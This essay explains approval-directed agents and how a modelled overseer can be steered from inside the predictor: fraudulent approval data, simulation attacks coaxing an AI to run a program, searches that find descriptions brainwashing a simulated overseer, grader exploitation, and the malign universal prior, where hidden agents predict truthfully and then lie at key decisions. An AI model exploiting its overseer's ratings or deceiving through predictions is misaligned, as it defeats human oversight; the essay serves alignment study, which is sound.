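# Steering a simulated or predicted overseer from inside the predictive model

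## How an AI can act on the approval of a modelled person

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by estimating how highly a particular person would rate it after considering it at length. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the idea in his essay *Approval directed agents*, dated 1 December 2014 and hosted on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

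Most writers on AI safety at the time assumed that a machine would be goal-directed, taking whatever action it expected to bring about some outcome, and asked how to give it a goal that people could live with. Christiano thought this approach was dangerous because a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction and hide the mistake. He suggested a machine that judges each possible action by what its owner would think of it, rather than pursuing an outcome of its own.

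The essay calls the agent Arthur and the person Hugh. Hugh is the *overseer*, the person whose judgement should decide what the AI does. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, which is Hugh's *reflective approval*, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In practice Hugh gives few of these ratings himself. A *predictor* computes them by learning to forecast his judgements or by simulating him, and this modelled Hugh is the *predicted overseer*.

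Arthur, the AI, takes an action only if it looks good both to Arthur and to Hugh, the modelled person, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good. Christiano answered that a hypothetical Hugh can do far more than a real one. He can oversee many agents at once, spend longer on a decision than it is worth, and use computers and assistants. He can also judge in fine detail, rating each of Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of rating the final move. A system built from many small approved steps like these could play much better than Hugh. Arthur could also help define a more capable overseer for its successor.

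How Hugh rates actions also matters, because Arthur chooses the action with the highest expected rating. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. Hugh should instead give a terrible rating to a crossing that ends in collapse and penalize needless caution only slightly, or reward a crossing only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

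The same rule works for a machine that answers questions, with candidate answers in place of actions. The machine gives the answer that Hugh would rate highest. Christiano described a more direct variant in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, in which the machine outputs the answer he would write after working on the question for a few days. It asks for his help 1% of the time and predicts what he would have said the other 99%. While he works, he can ask the machine any related question and receive his own predicted answer. This arrangement is close to the one he later idealised as HCH, "humans consulting HCH". If someone asks the machine what it should do next and it acts on the answer, it becomes an agent again.

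### Three ways of computing approval

Christiano went through three kinds of machinery that might produce Hugh's rating, from the easiest to work with to the hardest.

In the easy case, engineers have a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. They ask it how the overseer, Hugh, would rate action *a* from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program takes the action with the highest expected rating. The engineers only need to describe a stronger overseer to install one. They deliberately limit Hugh to a few hours because someone who thinks for a very long time, or who finds himself inside a thought experiment, might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. A few hours of thought make this less likely and are easier to predict.

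At the opposite extreme, the system shares no everyday concepts with its makers. It can judge only exact statements, such as "algorithm A returns output *y* on input *x*", so Hugh's reflective approval must be defined mathematically. Christiano (2012) had already attempted something similar in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which made precise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to specify what is good indirectly, by describing how to find out what is good. He did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but he claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. By 2014 he described its process of reflection as outlandish, though he still found it promising that progress was possible in such an extreme case.

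In the hardest case, the engineers have only a function learner, a program that uses example inputs and outputs to guess the output for a new input, so they must convey what "Hugh's approval" means through labelled examples alone. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two series: what its sensors report, and the values approval[T](*a*), the approval of action *a* at time T. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](*a*) and records the next observation. Hugh may enter a value for any time and any action, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur then updates its model. A clever enough learner eventually learns that approval[T](*a*) refers to whatever Hugh will enter afterwards. Christiano felt least comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

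He nonetheless based his later working proposal, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on learning from occasional human scores. A learning algorithm, A, proposes each action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. In the remaining 1%, a second algorithm, B, decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B challenges it, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from further agents of the same kind, and A has to propose again. Training pushes A towards the actions that would score best if the operator reviewed them. In the 99% of cases that nobody reviews, the action therefore depends entirely on what A has learned about the operator's scores, even though no part of the design is labelled a "model of the operator".

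### Why Arthur does not gain by influencing Hugh

An AI that seeks high ratings can get them by manipulating the rater. Theorists often illustrate this with AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximises its expected reward. AIXI would deceive or replace the person who gives the reward if doing so increased the reward it expected. Christiano argued that Arthur's rule removes this incentive, and he gave a small example.

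Suppose action X would cause Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. He would ordinarily give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, but if Arthur does X, he would give them 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that maximises the rating it actually receives compares 0.7 for doing X with 0.6 for doing Y, and does X. Arthur instead compares the two actions under a single set of beliefs about Hugh. If *q* is Arthur's estimate of the probability that it will do X, the expected rating is 0.5 + 0.2*q* for X and 0.6 + 0.2*q* for Y. The 0.2*q* term is the same for both, so Y scores 0.1 higher and Arthur chooses it, whatever the value of *q*. This comparison requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur did not choose.

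This example is an easy case because X raises every rating equally. A critic of the essay put a harder one to Christiano: an argument that would, once Hugh read it, convert him to alien values and make him approve of Arthur's having shown it to him. Four ratings now matter, because the ordinary Hugh and the converted Hugh each rate both showing the argument and doing nothing. Suppose the ordinary Hugh gives 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.1 to showing the argument, while the converted Hugh gives 0 and 1. AIXI compares the ordinary Hugh's 0.9 for doing nothing with the converted Hugh's 1 for showing the argument, so it shows the argument. Arthur weights the two Hughs by its own forecast of what it will do, so it shows the argument only if it already puts the probability of doing so above about 44%. That is better than AIXI, but forecasting that it will manipulate Hugh could lead Arthur to do so,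 and Christiano conceded that it was hard to know what would happen.

Christiano relied more on two other safeguards. Designers can keep each action too small to hold a whole plan for seizing control, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give the action if it did not happen. Under that definition, the converted Hugh's rating doesn't count, so Arthur gains nothing by influencing the living Hugh, unless Hugh would approve of his own manipulation or somebody else takes his place and does the approving. Christiano concluded that the main vulnerability now came from external actors.

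In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training programme that Christiano later built around approval-directed agents, but thinks the intuition behind such agents may be worth saving. He follows Abram Demski's 2018 formulation, in which the current human evaluates the plans. The plan "brainwash the human" then gets a low score because the human scoring it has not been brainwashed.

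### Steering from inside

The current human cannot score the plans directly, however. Byrnes thinks an advanced AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations, and the plans would be expressed in a world-model that people cannot read. A learned substitute therefore has to evaluate them, and he asks what happens when its judgments differ from the real person's. The safeguards against manipulating Hugh do not address this problem. They make Arthur's choice independent of what happens to the real Hugh, so Hugh's good sense protects the choice only as far as the predictor reproduces it. Whatever raises the predictor's output for an action makes Arthur more likely to take that action, and Hugh is not there to object.

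A predictor can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the questions it will face in use. Christiano noticed this problem in his question-answering design. If the training questions are random files, almost all of them are gibberish, so a predictor could get every sensible question wrong without seriously affecting its overall performance. He proposed that the predictor also generate the training questions, by forecasting which questions the machine would face, so that they would come from the same distribution as the questions in use. This remedy assumes that the predictor makes those forecasts well.

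*Steering from inside* means changing the computed approval of an action by acting on the model that computes it, without changing the merits of the action. Improving a plan so that Hugh would rightly like it better is not steering, and neither is bribing the living Hugh. There are three points of entry:

- what the model is shown, which includes the description of the action and the examples from which the predictor learns;
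- what the predictor contains, since a process inside it might have aims of its own;
- the deliberation it simulates, where one bad conclusion can feed into others.

Christiano thought that approval-direction fails gracefully, which gave him a general reason not to expect much trouble here. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave lackadaisically, and someone would soon notice. A botched attempt to specify Hugh would probably produce something inert, and was unlikely to pick out a different intelligence of Hugh's calibre by accident. This reasoning is much less reassuring about errors that some process selects for their effect on Arthur than about errors with no particular direction, and the 1 December 2014 essay already listed three such selected errors.

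One is fraudulent training data, where someone other than Hugh might get access to the record of approval and enter false values. Arthur predicts what the record will eventually contain, so the false values could affect its behaviour as soon as it expects them, before anyone has entered them. In what Christiano called the most pathological version, this change in Arthur's behaviour is what gives the intruder access.

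An AI may also act on a modelled person's approval because it has been persuaded that it is in a manipulator's simulation. Christiano describes this case in Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions* for an AI that imitates its user and consults the user 1% of the time, and he notes that the discussion applies equally to approval-directed agents. The AI receives a message urging it to run a program P. P would create N copies of the AI in exactly its present state, except that another program would answer whenever a copy tried to consult a human. That program's response to the message is to run P. The message also says that, with some small probability ε, such an attack has already begun. The real user would discard the message but the simulated "user" would run P, so an AI that wants to predict its user correctly has to estimate which of the two it is dealing with.

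Let *p* be the probability that the AI runs P. The copies exist with probability *q* = ε + *p* − ε*p*. On one natural way of counting, the AI should expect *q*N instances of itself inside simulations and one outside, so its probability of being inside is *q*N/(*q*N + 1), and it should run P with that same probability. Suppose ε is one in a million and N is ten million. Even if the AI starts with no inclination to run P, *q*N is 10 and its probability of being inside is 10/11. That raises *p*, which raises *q* in turn, until *p* settles very close to 1. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that gives no weight to simulations, but designers may not know whether their training has produced such an AI. The attacker also doesn't need access to the user's computer. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* extends the worry to a remote superintelligence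 that runs so many copies of an AI that a simulation becomes the most likely explanation of what the AI observes.

The remaining case is a program that mimics Hugh's judgements in order to influence what Arthur does later. A learner looks for a simple explanation of the ratings it has seen. A universal prior treats every computer program as a hypothesis and halves its weight for each extra bit of length. Under this prior, the simplest explanation might be a short program that reproduces Hugh's ratings faithfully to gain that influence.

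None of these three cases arises through the simulated deliberation. Christiano raised that possibility in the essay on considered judgement. He acknowledged that an answer that harms its reader might spread through a network of related questions, but he was optimistic that enough scrutiny would catch it.

In 2014 he wrote that the three cases "mostly seem quite obscure but may be worth having in mind". He later wrote that the simulation attack, too, was probably not a deal-breaker. He expected such failures to appear in fairly weak systems long before they could be catastrophic, and he saw several partial remedies. One was a watchdog that calls in the human whenever it sees even a one-in-a-million chance of a critical failure, so it would be enough for the AI to assign even a very small probability to its situation being real. He thought the most promising remedy was to shape how the system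 reasons, so that it can know about simulated copies of itself without acting any differently.

He had also observed that the version of Arthur that learns from examples seemed the most likely to have such problems. In 2014 it was the one he liked least of three options. In a note he later added to the essay, he wrote that he now believed one could aim for systems trained almost end to end by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its error. He wrote that, of his three cases, such systems most resemble the one that learns from examples.

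## Inputs that mislead an accurate model of the overseer

A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined a predictor that makes no mistakes about Hugh, the overseer. A computer with unlimited power has a scan of Hugh accurate to the atom. It runs a copy of him in a virtual box, shows the copy a detailed description of something Arthur, the agent, could do, and reads the copy's approval from a dial. It repeats this for everything Arthur could do and carries out whatever scored highest. The commenter thought it obvious that the winner would be a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving.

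If some descriptions would make Hugh give a plan the highest rating for reasons unrelated to its merits, a search through every possible description will reach them, and it keeps whatever scores highest. The machine can therefore end up brainwashing Hugh even though no part of it is designed to. Decision theorists call a milder form of this problem the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the option with the highest of several imperfect estimates tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and this tendency grows with the number of options.

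Christiano replied that the search finds such a sequence only if it rates whole sequences. If it rates one action at a time, it looks for single actions that Hugh approves of, and a small action leaves little room for an elaborate message. He added that the brainwashing sequence would do its damage when the computer described it to Hugh, not when Arthur carried it out. This is only partly reassuring, because Arthur would still carry out a sequence that nobody had judged soundly.

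Christiano also said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the candidates. Amplification is meant to achieve this by strengthening the overseer along with the agent. It helps only if the agent has no relevant information that Hugh cannot see, and Christiano conceded that even a dumb generator will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough. In a later debate, a critic doubted that AI supervisors could judge complex and dangerous plans unlike anything in their training. Christiano asked why the planning AI would be able to cope with such plans if the supervisors could not, and he did not think the critic's answers explained the difference.

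### Inherited and learned vulnerabilities

The atom-precise copy has only *inherited vulnerabilities*, which are weaknesses the living Hugh also has. If an argument could persuade Hugh of anything, it could do the same to the copy. A predictor that learns from examples of his ratings also has *learned vulnerabilities*, which Hugh doesn't share. It might rate a page of gibberish 0.99 because the page shares some statistical feature with plans Hugh liked, even though Hugh would throw it away.

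Better training reduces the learned vulnerabilities, because each one makes the predicted rating differ from Hugh's, and training penalises such differences. It doesn't correct an inherited vulnerability, because the predictor correctly forecasts that the argument will persuade Hugh, which leaves no difference to penalise. A more accurate predictor may even pick up a weakness of Hugh's that a cruder one missed. Asking for his reflective approval helps only if longer thought protects him, and some arguments may persuade him only after hours of thought.

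The living Hugh manages despite these weaknesses partly because few people search for them. A simulated Hugh can face millions of descriptions. If the computer resets him each time, he doesn't remember the earlier attempts, so he can't grow suspicious.

The chance that a search finds a weakness depends on how rare the weakness is and how many candidates the search tries. Suppose a share *p* of candidates, say one in a million, are exploits, meaning descriptions that get a higher rating than every honest option. Arthur draws *n* candidates at random and takes the one with the highest rating, so it takes an exploit whenever the draw contains at least one. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

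| Candidates | Chance of choosing an exploit, if one in a million is an exploit | Chance if one in ten million is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 100 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The last column shows what a better predictor could achieve if nine in ten exploits were learned and training removed all of those. The search could then consider ten times as many candidates at the same risk.

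The same arithmetic supports Christiano's advice to rate single actions. If Arthur has ten options at each of seven steps, there are ten million possible sequences, but choosing one step at a time takes only 70 ratings. If one candidate in a million is an exploit in both cases, rating single actions cuts the risk of encountering an exploit from near certainty to 0.007%. The advantage disappears if a single action can be a long message, because the number of possible messages is again enormous.

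The rates in this example are invented, and real searches rarely draw candidates at random. A program that repeatedly alters its best candidate and keeps each change that raises the rating could find an exploit in far fewer than a million attempts. Experiments with learned ratings have measured how such optimisation goes wrong. Capping the rating at 1 does not solve the problem, because excellent plans and exploits may both receive a 1, and the outcome then depends on how many of each there are.

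### Quantilizers

Arthur could also avoid exploits by not always taking the highest-rated candidate. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger with an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts from a distribution of actions that the designers already trust, such as the actions people take when they do the task themselves. It ranks these actions by their ratings, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one at random, in proportion to how common each was in the original distribution.

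If *q* is 1%, the quantilizer discards 99% of the distribution and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 100 so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, however misleading its rating. In general, the probability of choosing a harmful action and the expected harm each rise by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If one action in a million is an exploit, the quantilizer chooses an exploit with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, which is about the same risk as taking the highest-rated of 100 random candidates.

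The guarantee reduces performance. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average action from the top 1% lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of a million honest actions lies about 4.9 above it. Designers can recover some of the difference by choosing a smaller *q*, but the bound on the risk rises as *q* falls. When *q* reaches one in a million, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks that people already do well once in a hundred attempts, but helps little when good solutions are as rare as exploits.

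One critic expressed this limit in terms of information, arguing that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that has to describe its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/*q*) bits. With *q* at 1%, that is less than seven bits. The critic judged quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had not been satisfied. That verdict is too sweeping for tasks where seven bits of selection are enough, but the argument does explain why quantilizers cannot replace a powerful search.

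The bound also applies to each decision separately. An agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing an exploit, has a 63% chance of choosing at least one exploit. If each of the billions of evaluations that Byrnes expects involved a separate choice, even a tiny risk per choice would add up.

Quantilization depends on the trusted distribution. The essay *when to use quantilization* assumes that teachers may forget some possible failures when they write a reward function, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. Without such an assumption, no strategy can guarantee good performance. If these omissions can only make an action worse than its rating, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed minimum. If people's actions also have distant effects, good or bad, that no reward function includes, imitating people without favouring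 the highest-rated actions is safer. A uniform distribution over all possible plans would be a poor starting point, because nobody has reason to trust a typical plan in it.

### Approving each step of the reasoning

A quantilizer limits how hard Arthur searches for a high rating. In his essay, Christiano also suggested a way to stop Arthur from searching for Hugh's mistakes at all. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur must decide which calculations to run and which possibilities to consider. If it makes these decisions only to get the best final rating, it has a goal after all, and exploiting Hugh is one way to achieve it. Under *internal approval-direction*, Arthur instead runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Hugh might wrongly give a high rating to a hypnotic message, but he would not approve of the earlier step "look for messages that hypnotise Hugh", so Arthur would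 not look for one.

A critic objected that this only moves the errors in Hugh's ratings down one level, because Hugh now has to judge steps of reasoning and can misjudge those too. Another commenter similarly complained that each level can solve the brainwashing problem for the level above but still faces the same problem itself.

Christiano answered that trouble arises only if something goal-directed operates below the lowest level that Hugh's approval governs. Approval has to stop somewhere, because computing what Hugh would approve of involves moving data between registers, and the computation could never begin if every such move needed his approval. Below that level, Christiano's design relies on fixed instructions and simple heuristics. Fixed instructions do not search for anything, including Hugh's errors.

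This works best for a program whose lowest steps somebody wrote and understands. With gradient descent, an optimisation process runs beneath every step that Hugh could approve. Christiano came to accept this kind of training, but said the point about internal approval was not really relevant to "prosaic AGI", meaning general AI built with roughly current methods. Even in the early discussion of the essay, his largest concern was whether many small approval-directed steps would add up to an approval-directed agent. He thought this might be more brittle than building a goal-directed agent from goal-directed parts.

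### Turner's case against optimising a grader

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should give up this kind of arrangement. He described it as an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that evaluates them, with the actor optimising mainly or only for the grader's output. The actor doesn't need to tamper with anything physical, and the grader can be a person who exists only in a hypothetical question.

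He illustrated the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. He compared two versions of the son: "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, and "evaluation-child", who cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Evaluation-child picks the plan that his model of her rates highest. The two behave alike at first. Then evaluation-child's model of his mother starts rating plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on him. Once evaluation-child is far cleverer, he discovers that if he draws certain runes on a blackboard and tilts his head by 63 degrees, his model of her returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child could also be wrong about what hard work involves, but he has no reason to look for ways to be wrong.

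Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were reasonably smarter. If he is right, Christiano's hope of keeping the overseer ahead of the generator fails, but Turner gave the percentages as judgements, without a derivation. He accepted that exploits would be fairly mild for an approval-directed agent with a small set of actions, but expected serious ones once an action could be as rich as three paragraphs of English.

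Turner imagined enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years evaluating a plan, and argued that some long plan would still impair all of them and make them give it a huge score. Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety, answered that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan, and would return an error if he was still unsure that he could evaluate it safely. Turner replied that Dai would still be hacked unless the whole procedure amounted to a perfectly robust grading function.

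Dai also pointed out that charitable funders constantly read proposals from applicants trying to impress them, and that they respond by making their evaluations harder to fool rather than concluding that grant-making is doomed. Turner agreed that funders should do this if such applicants exist, but he saw no reason to build an AI that behaves like those applicants.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner had compared a flawed grader with a flawless set of values. An attempt to raise value-child might produce "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work, and so enrols in ever harder courses and gets ever worse grades. Similarly, trainers who mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward an AI for it may teach the AI to value pictures of diamonds, which a powerful AI would then pursue with all its ability. Shah also argued that a grader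 only needs to be robust enough that the particular agent it grades cannot exploit its errors.

Turner thought that values tolerate imperfection better than graders do. If a grader greatly overrates even one of the exponentially many possible plans, an unlimited search will find that plan. But a person can love his mother imperfectly for a lifetime without searching for situations in which his love would go wrong.

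Turner and Shah could not settle which designs the argument applies to. Turner outlined in code an agent that cares about diamonds. Shah noted that this agent also tries changes to its plan and keeps those that score better on an internal evaluation, and he could not see why this did not count as optimising a grader. Turner acknowledged he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction. His argument is therefore much stronger against unlimited searches over rich plans than against every design that uses approval.

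### Approval without amplification

In his essay of March 2026, Byrnes looks for a working example of approval-direction in human pride.

Suppose a man greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love to have his approval. He might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into believing that the man is honest. He usually won't, because the Hugh he imagines is appalled while he is still considering the trick, even though the real Hugh would be impressed once it had worked. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward in the brain that he calls "Approval Reward". When the man thinks of himself as honest, he feels pride, which is immediately pleasant. The imagined Hugh thus evaluates plans inside a working general intelligence, without a hierarchy of copies or any amplification.

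If Byrnes is right about the psychology, a capable mind can be built this way, but it is unclear how well the arrangement would work under a determined search. The imagined Hugh is a learned model, and Byrnes notes that what matters is what the admirer believes Hugh feels, whether or not Hugh feels it. People sometimes persuade themselves that someone they admire would understand. A commenter worried that no feedback would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good.

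Byrnes also leaves open how the imagined supervisor could judge ideas that the real one does not understand. He gives the example of an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that would mean nothing to its supervisor. He says he does not know whether the analogy leads to a plan for safe AI.

### Recognising manipulation

Any of these designs would be safer if something could recognise an exploit before Hugh's rating took effect. Christiano gave a reason to expect that this is possible in an exchange with Dai about persuasion by AI. Dai imagined an attacker who tells an AI assistant to talk Christiano, perhaps over a very long period, into believing some ideology and spreading it to his friends. Dai asked how Christiano's own AI could tell this apart from a normal conversation.

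Christiano thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one that seems most likely to manipulate him, an equally sophisticated defender will make the same prediction about its effect. The defender can then block the message or explain the error it invites.

He supported this with a simple model. Let *X* be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, *X′* the judgement the person actually reaches, and *X″* the person's AI's best guess at *X*. An attacker sends a message to shift *X′*, hoping that *X″* will shift with it. If the AI has all the information the attacker has, it predicts the message's effect and corrects for it. For example, if both predict that the message will add 0.3 to the person's rating of any plan, the AI subtracts 0.3. The attacker therefore cannot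 push *X″* in any direction they can predict.

The protection depends on the AI knowing what the attacker knows, and on *X* having a clear meaning. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation and that an attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not. Dai worried most about philosophical arguments, where the person and his AI might both be unable to find the error.

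A defender can also fail because it sees too little. Suppose the attacker drafts eight natural-sounding messages and shows the defender only the one that most favours some conclusion. Half of an honest speaker's messages favour the conclusion more than the median message does, so a single message of this kind proves little. The attacker's pick does so 99.6% of the time. Ten such messages in a row would be about 96% likely from the attacker, but only about 0.1% likely from an honest speaker whose messages vary at random. Christiano therefore expected the defender to notice the pattern after a few messages. However, if honest reasoning also leads steadily towards the conclusion, an honest speaker would produce a similar run, and the defender could not rely on the pattern.

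Dai's attacker chooses a message for its expected effect on the listener, so the defender has to match the attacker's understanding of manipulation. A brute-force search for descriptions to show the simulated Hugh in the box needs no such understanding. It tries descriptions, reads the dial and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can find a description that brainwashes Hugh without representing brainwashing. The search needs only computing time to produce the exploit, but recognising it requires some understanding of why Hugh approved.

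Even if Arthur could recognise the exploit, it would still take the action with the highest predicted rating. Its knowledge would protect Hugh only if the design made the rating depend on it, for instance by having Arthur warn the simulated Hugh before he reads the plan. But the warning is another input to Hugh, and a search for high ratings could exploit it too. Christiano later proposed meta-execution, which instead limits each copy of the overseer to a small piece of the problem and so leaves less room for a manipulative message.

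## Hypotheses inside the predictor that have aims of their own

A misleading input does harm only if someone or some search process shows it to the modelled person. But a predictor can give false ratings even when no input is misleading, because one of the hypotheses it relies on might contain agents who want those ratings to be false. Researchers have analysed this possibility most fully for an idealised predictor that considers every computer program at once.

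### Predicting with every possible program

Suppose a machine has a record of bits from a camera and must predict the next bit. Infinitely many rules fit any finite record, so the machine needs a way to weigh them. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, treats each rule as a program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it.

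Mark Xu gives an example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). To predict what follows 0101, the machine compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. If the shortest program for the first has 10 bits and the shortest for the second has 14, the first has 16 times the weight. If longer programs are ignored, the machine assigns a probability of about 94% to the next bit being 0.

Running time doesn't affect the weight. A program that simulates a galaxy for a trillion years to print one bit counts as simple if its code is short. Length also depends on the programming language. A program in one language can run in another through a translator, so changing the language changes each length by at most a fixed amount. That amount can be large enough to reorder the hypotheses.

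Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. Theorists value it for a guarantee about its errors, measured by *log loss*. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a forecast of 50% loses one bit and one of 25% loses two. Suppose an honest program of K bits gives the whole record a probability of P. The universal prior is a mixture of all programs and includes this one with weight 2^−K, so it gives the record a probability of at least 2^−K × P. Its total loss therefore exceeds the honest program's by at most K bits, however long the record grows.

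### A person defined by a search over programs

Christiano's 2012 formalisation of indirect normativity relied on this kind of simplicity weighting. His definition of the AI's goal starts from detailed recordings of a person's brain and searches through all programs for a simple model that explains them. It then places the modelled person, again called Hugh, in a virtual environment with a computer that has unlimited time and memory. Hugh can create companions, run experiments and think for as long as he likes before he outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximise. Hugh's computation may include a simulation of the AI, so he can reward it for behaving well.

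The AI only has to reason about the result of this computation and never has to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the result to the number of primes below an astronomically large number, which is easy to define and very hard to compute. Christiano hoped the AI could draw any conclusion about Hugh that people can, for instance that he would object to torture.

A critic asked what would happen if the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the recordings, a short code from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct them. An unlimited search could still recover the recordings, so the definition would pick out the same Hugh, and people would still expect him to object to torture. But the AI could not learn from the definition whether he would object. Christiano had suggested that the AI could also use people's understanding of each other, for example by asking them.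 The critic wondered what the AI would ask, given that nobody knows how to formalise "torture".

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that every simplification in the brain model is an ethical decision. One reason to leave out hunger is that hungry people think less clearly and give less to others, but the capacity for hunger may also be part of what makes people sympathise with others. The designers would have to settle such questions before Hugh began to reflect on them.

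The search for a program also introduces a danger that no designer chooses. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) noted that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist mostly of that description, so almost none of it will be specific to the person. He listed a similar problem for cases where an agent with far more resources is simulating the person.

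The recordings cover only what Hugh's brain did while the equipment was running. For everything afterwards, the definition relies on whichever program the search selected. If that program models Hugh's neurons, his reflection continues roughly as it would in life. If it instead contains a civilisation that has been reproducing his brain activity, the civilisation decides what "Hugh" concludes. A flaw in the prior therefore distorts the judgment of what is good. Observations can't expose the error, as they would for a false weather forecast, because Hugh's century of reflection takes place only inside the definition.

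### How agents could come to control predictions

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that agents inside simulated universes probably control the largest part of the universal prior wherever somebody uses it for an important decision. Xu fills in the argument by asking how a program could predict what a person will type next. It could do so in at least four ways:

- simulate the person and the immediate surroundings;
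- simulate the Earth and pick out the person;
- simulate our universe from its beginning and pick out the person;
- simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and print what their simulation shows.

A program that simulates the typist's surroundings has to describe everything in the room. The universe probably had much simpler starting conditions, so a program that simulates all of it might be shorter, even with the extra code for finding the typist. A program that simulates a different universe could be shorter still, if that universe is simpler than ours and its inhabitants find the typist themselves.

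Xu uses an invented programming language to show why the shortest program can be an indirect one. The language is Python, except that the programmer must type each character of code ten times. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type that one command with its characters repeated and put everything else in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all short programs would bypass them.

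The argument starts from the claim that very short programs can produce intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He estimates that the rules take about 4 bytes in a favourable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life about 8, and an instruction for reading bits out of the grid about 2. He acknowledges that the figure for the starting pattern is a guess. Allowing for error, he suggests that a program for a universe with agents in it would take 10 to 1,000 bytes.

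Intelligent agents in such a universe might spread until they control most of it. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that programs simulating their universe have substantial weight in the universal prior. They can then consider which parts of their universe such a program might read to produce its output. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could control its output by moving iron. That program is too complicated to have much weight, but agents could look for places that much shorter programs would read. In the Game of Life, these might include the cells that were alive at the start.

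The agents next look for worlds where somebody uses the prior to make decisions. They simulate those worlds and output the bits the user is about to observe. Because these predictions are correct, their program keeps its weight while worse predictors lose theirs. When the user faces a decision the agents care about, they output a false prediction. If the data were Hugh's ratings, they would predict his ratings correctly until Arthur, the approval-directed agent, considered an action they wanted it to take, and then predict a very high rating. Xu's example of a decision worth influencing is the choice of which program to write and run next, which the agents could use to write themselves into our universe.

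An honest program also predicts correctly, so the agents gain influence only if their program is about as short as the honest one. Christiano thought the agents had an advantage because they can consider only sensors whose data will guide important decisions. An honest program has to specify one sensor among all the places in a universe where someone could read data, most of which matter to nobody. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough. Ignoring the rest saves the agents 20 to 30 bits on the choice of universe and another 10 on the choice of decision. Christiano called this the anthropic update.

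Xu also thinks it takes about a million bytes to specify one particular important decision made with the prior, compared with at most 1,000 for a universe with agents. The difference leaves ample room for further details that would give the agents a motive. But it doesn't show that a malign program is shorter than the best honest one, because both have to account for the same observations.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and later switches to false predictions need not be longer than one that never switches, because nobody has to write the switch into the code. The code contains the physics of a universe, and the agents who evolve there decide when to lie.

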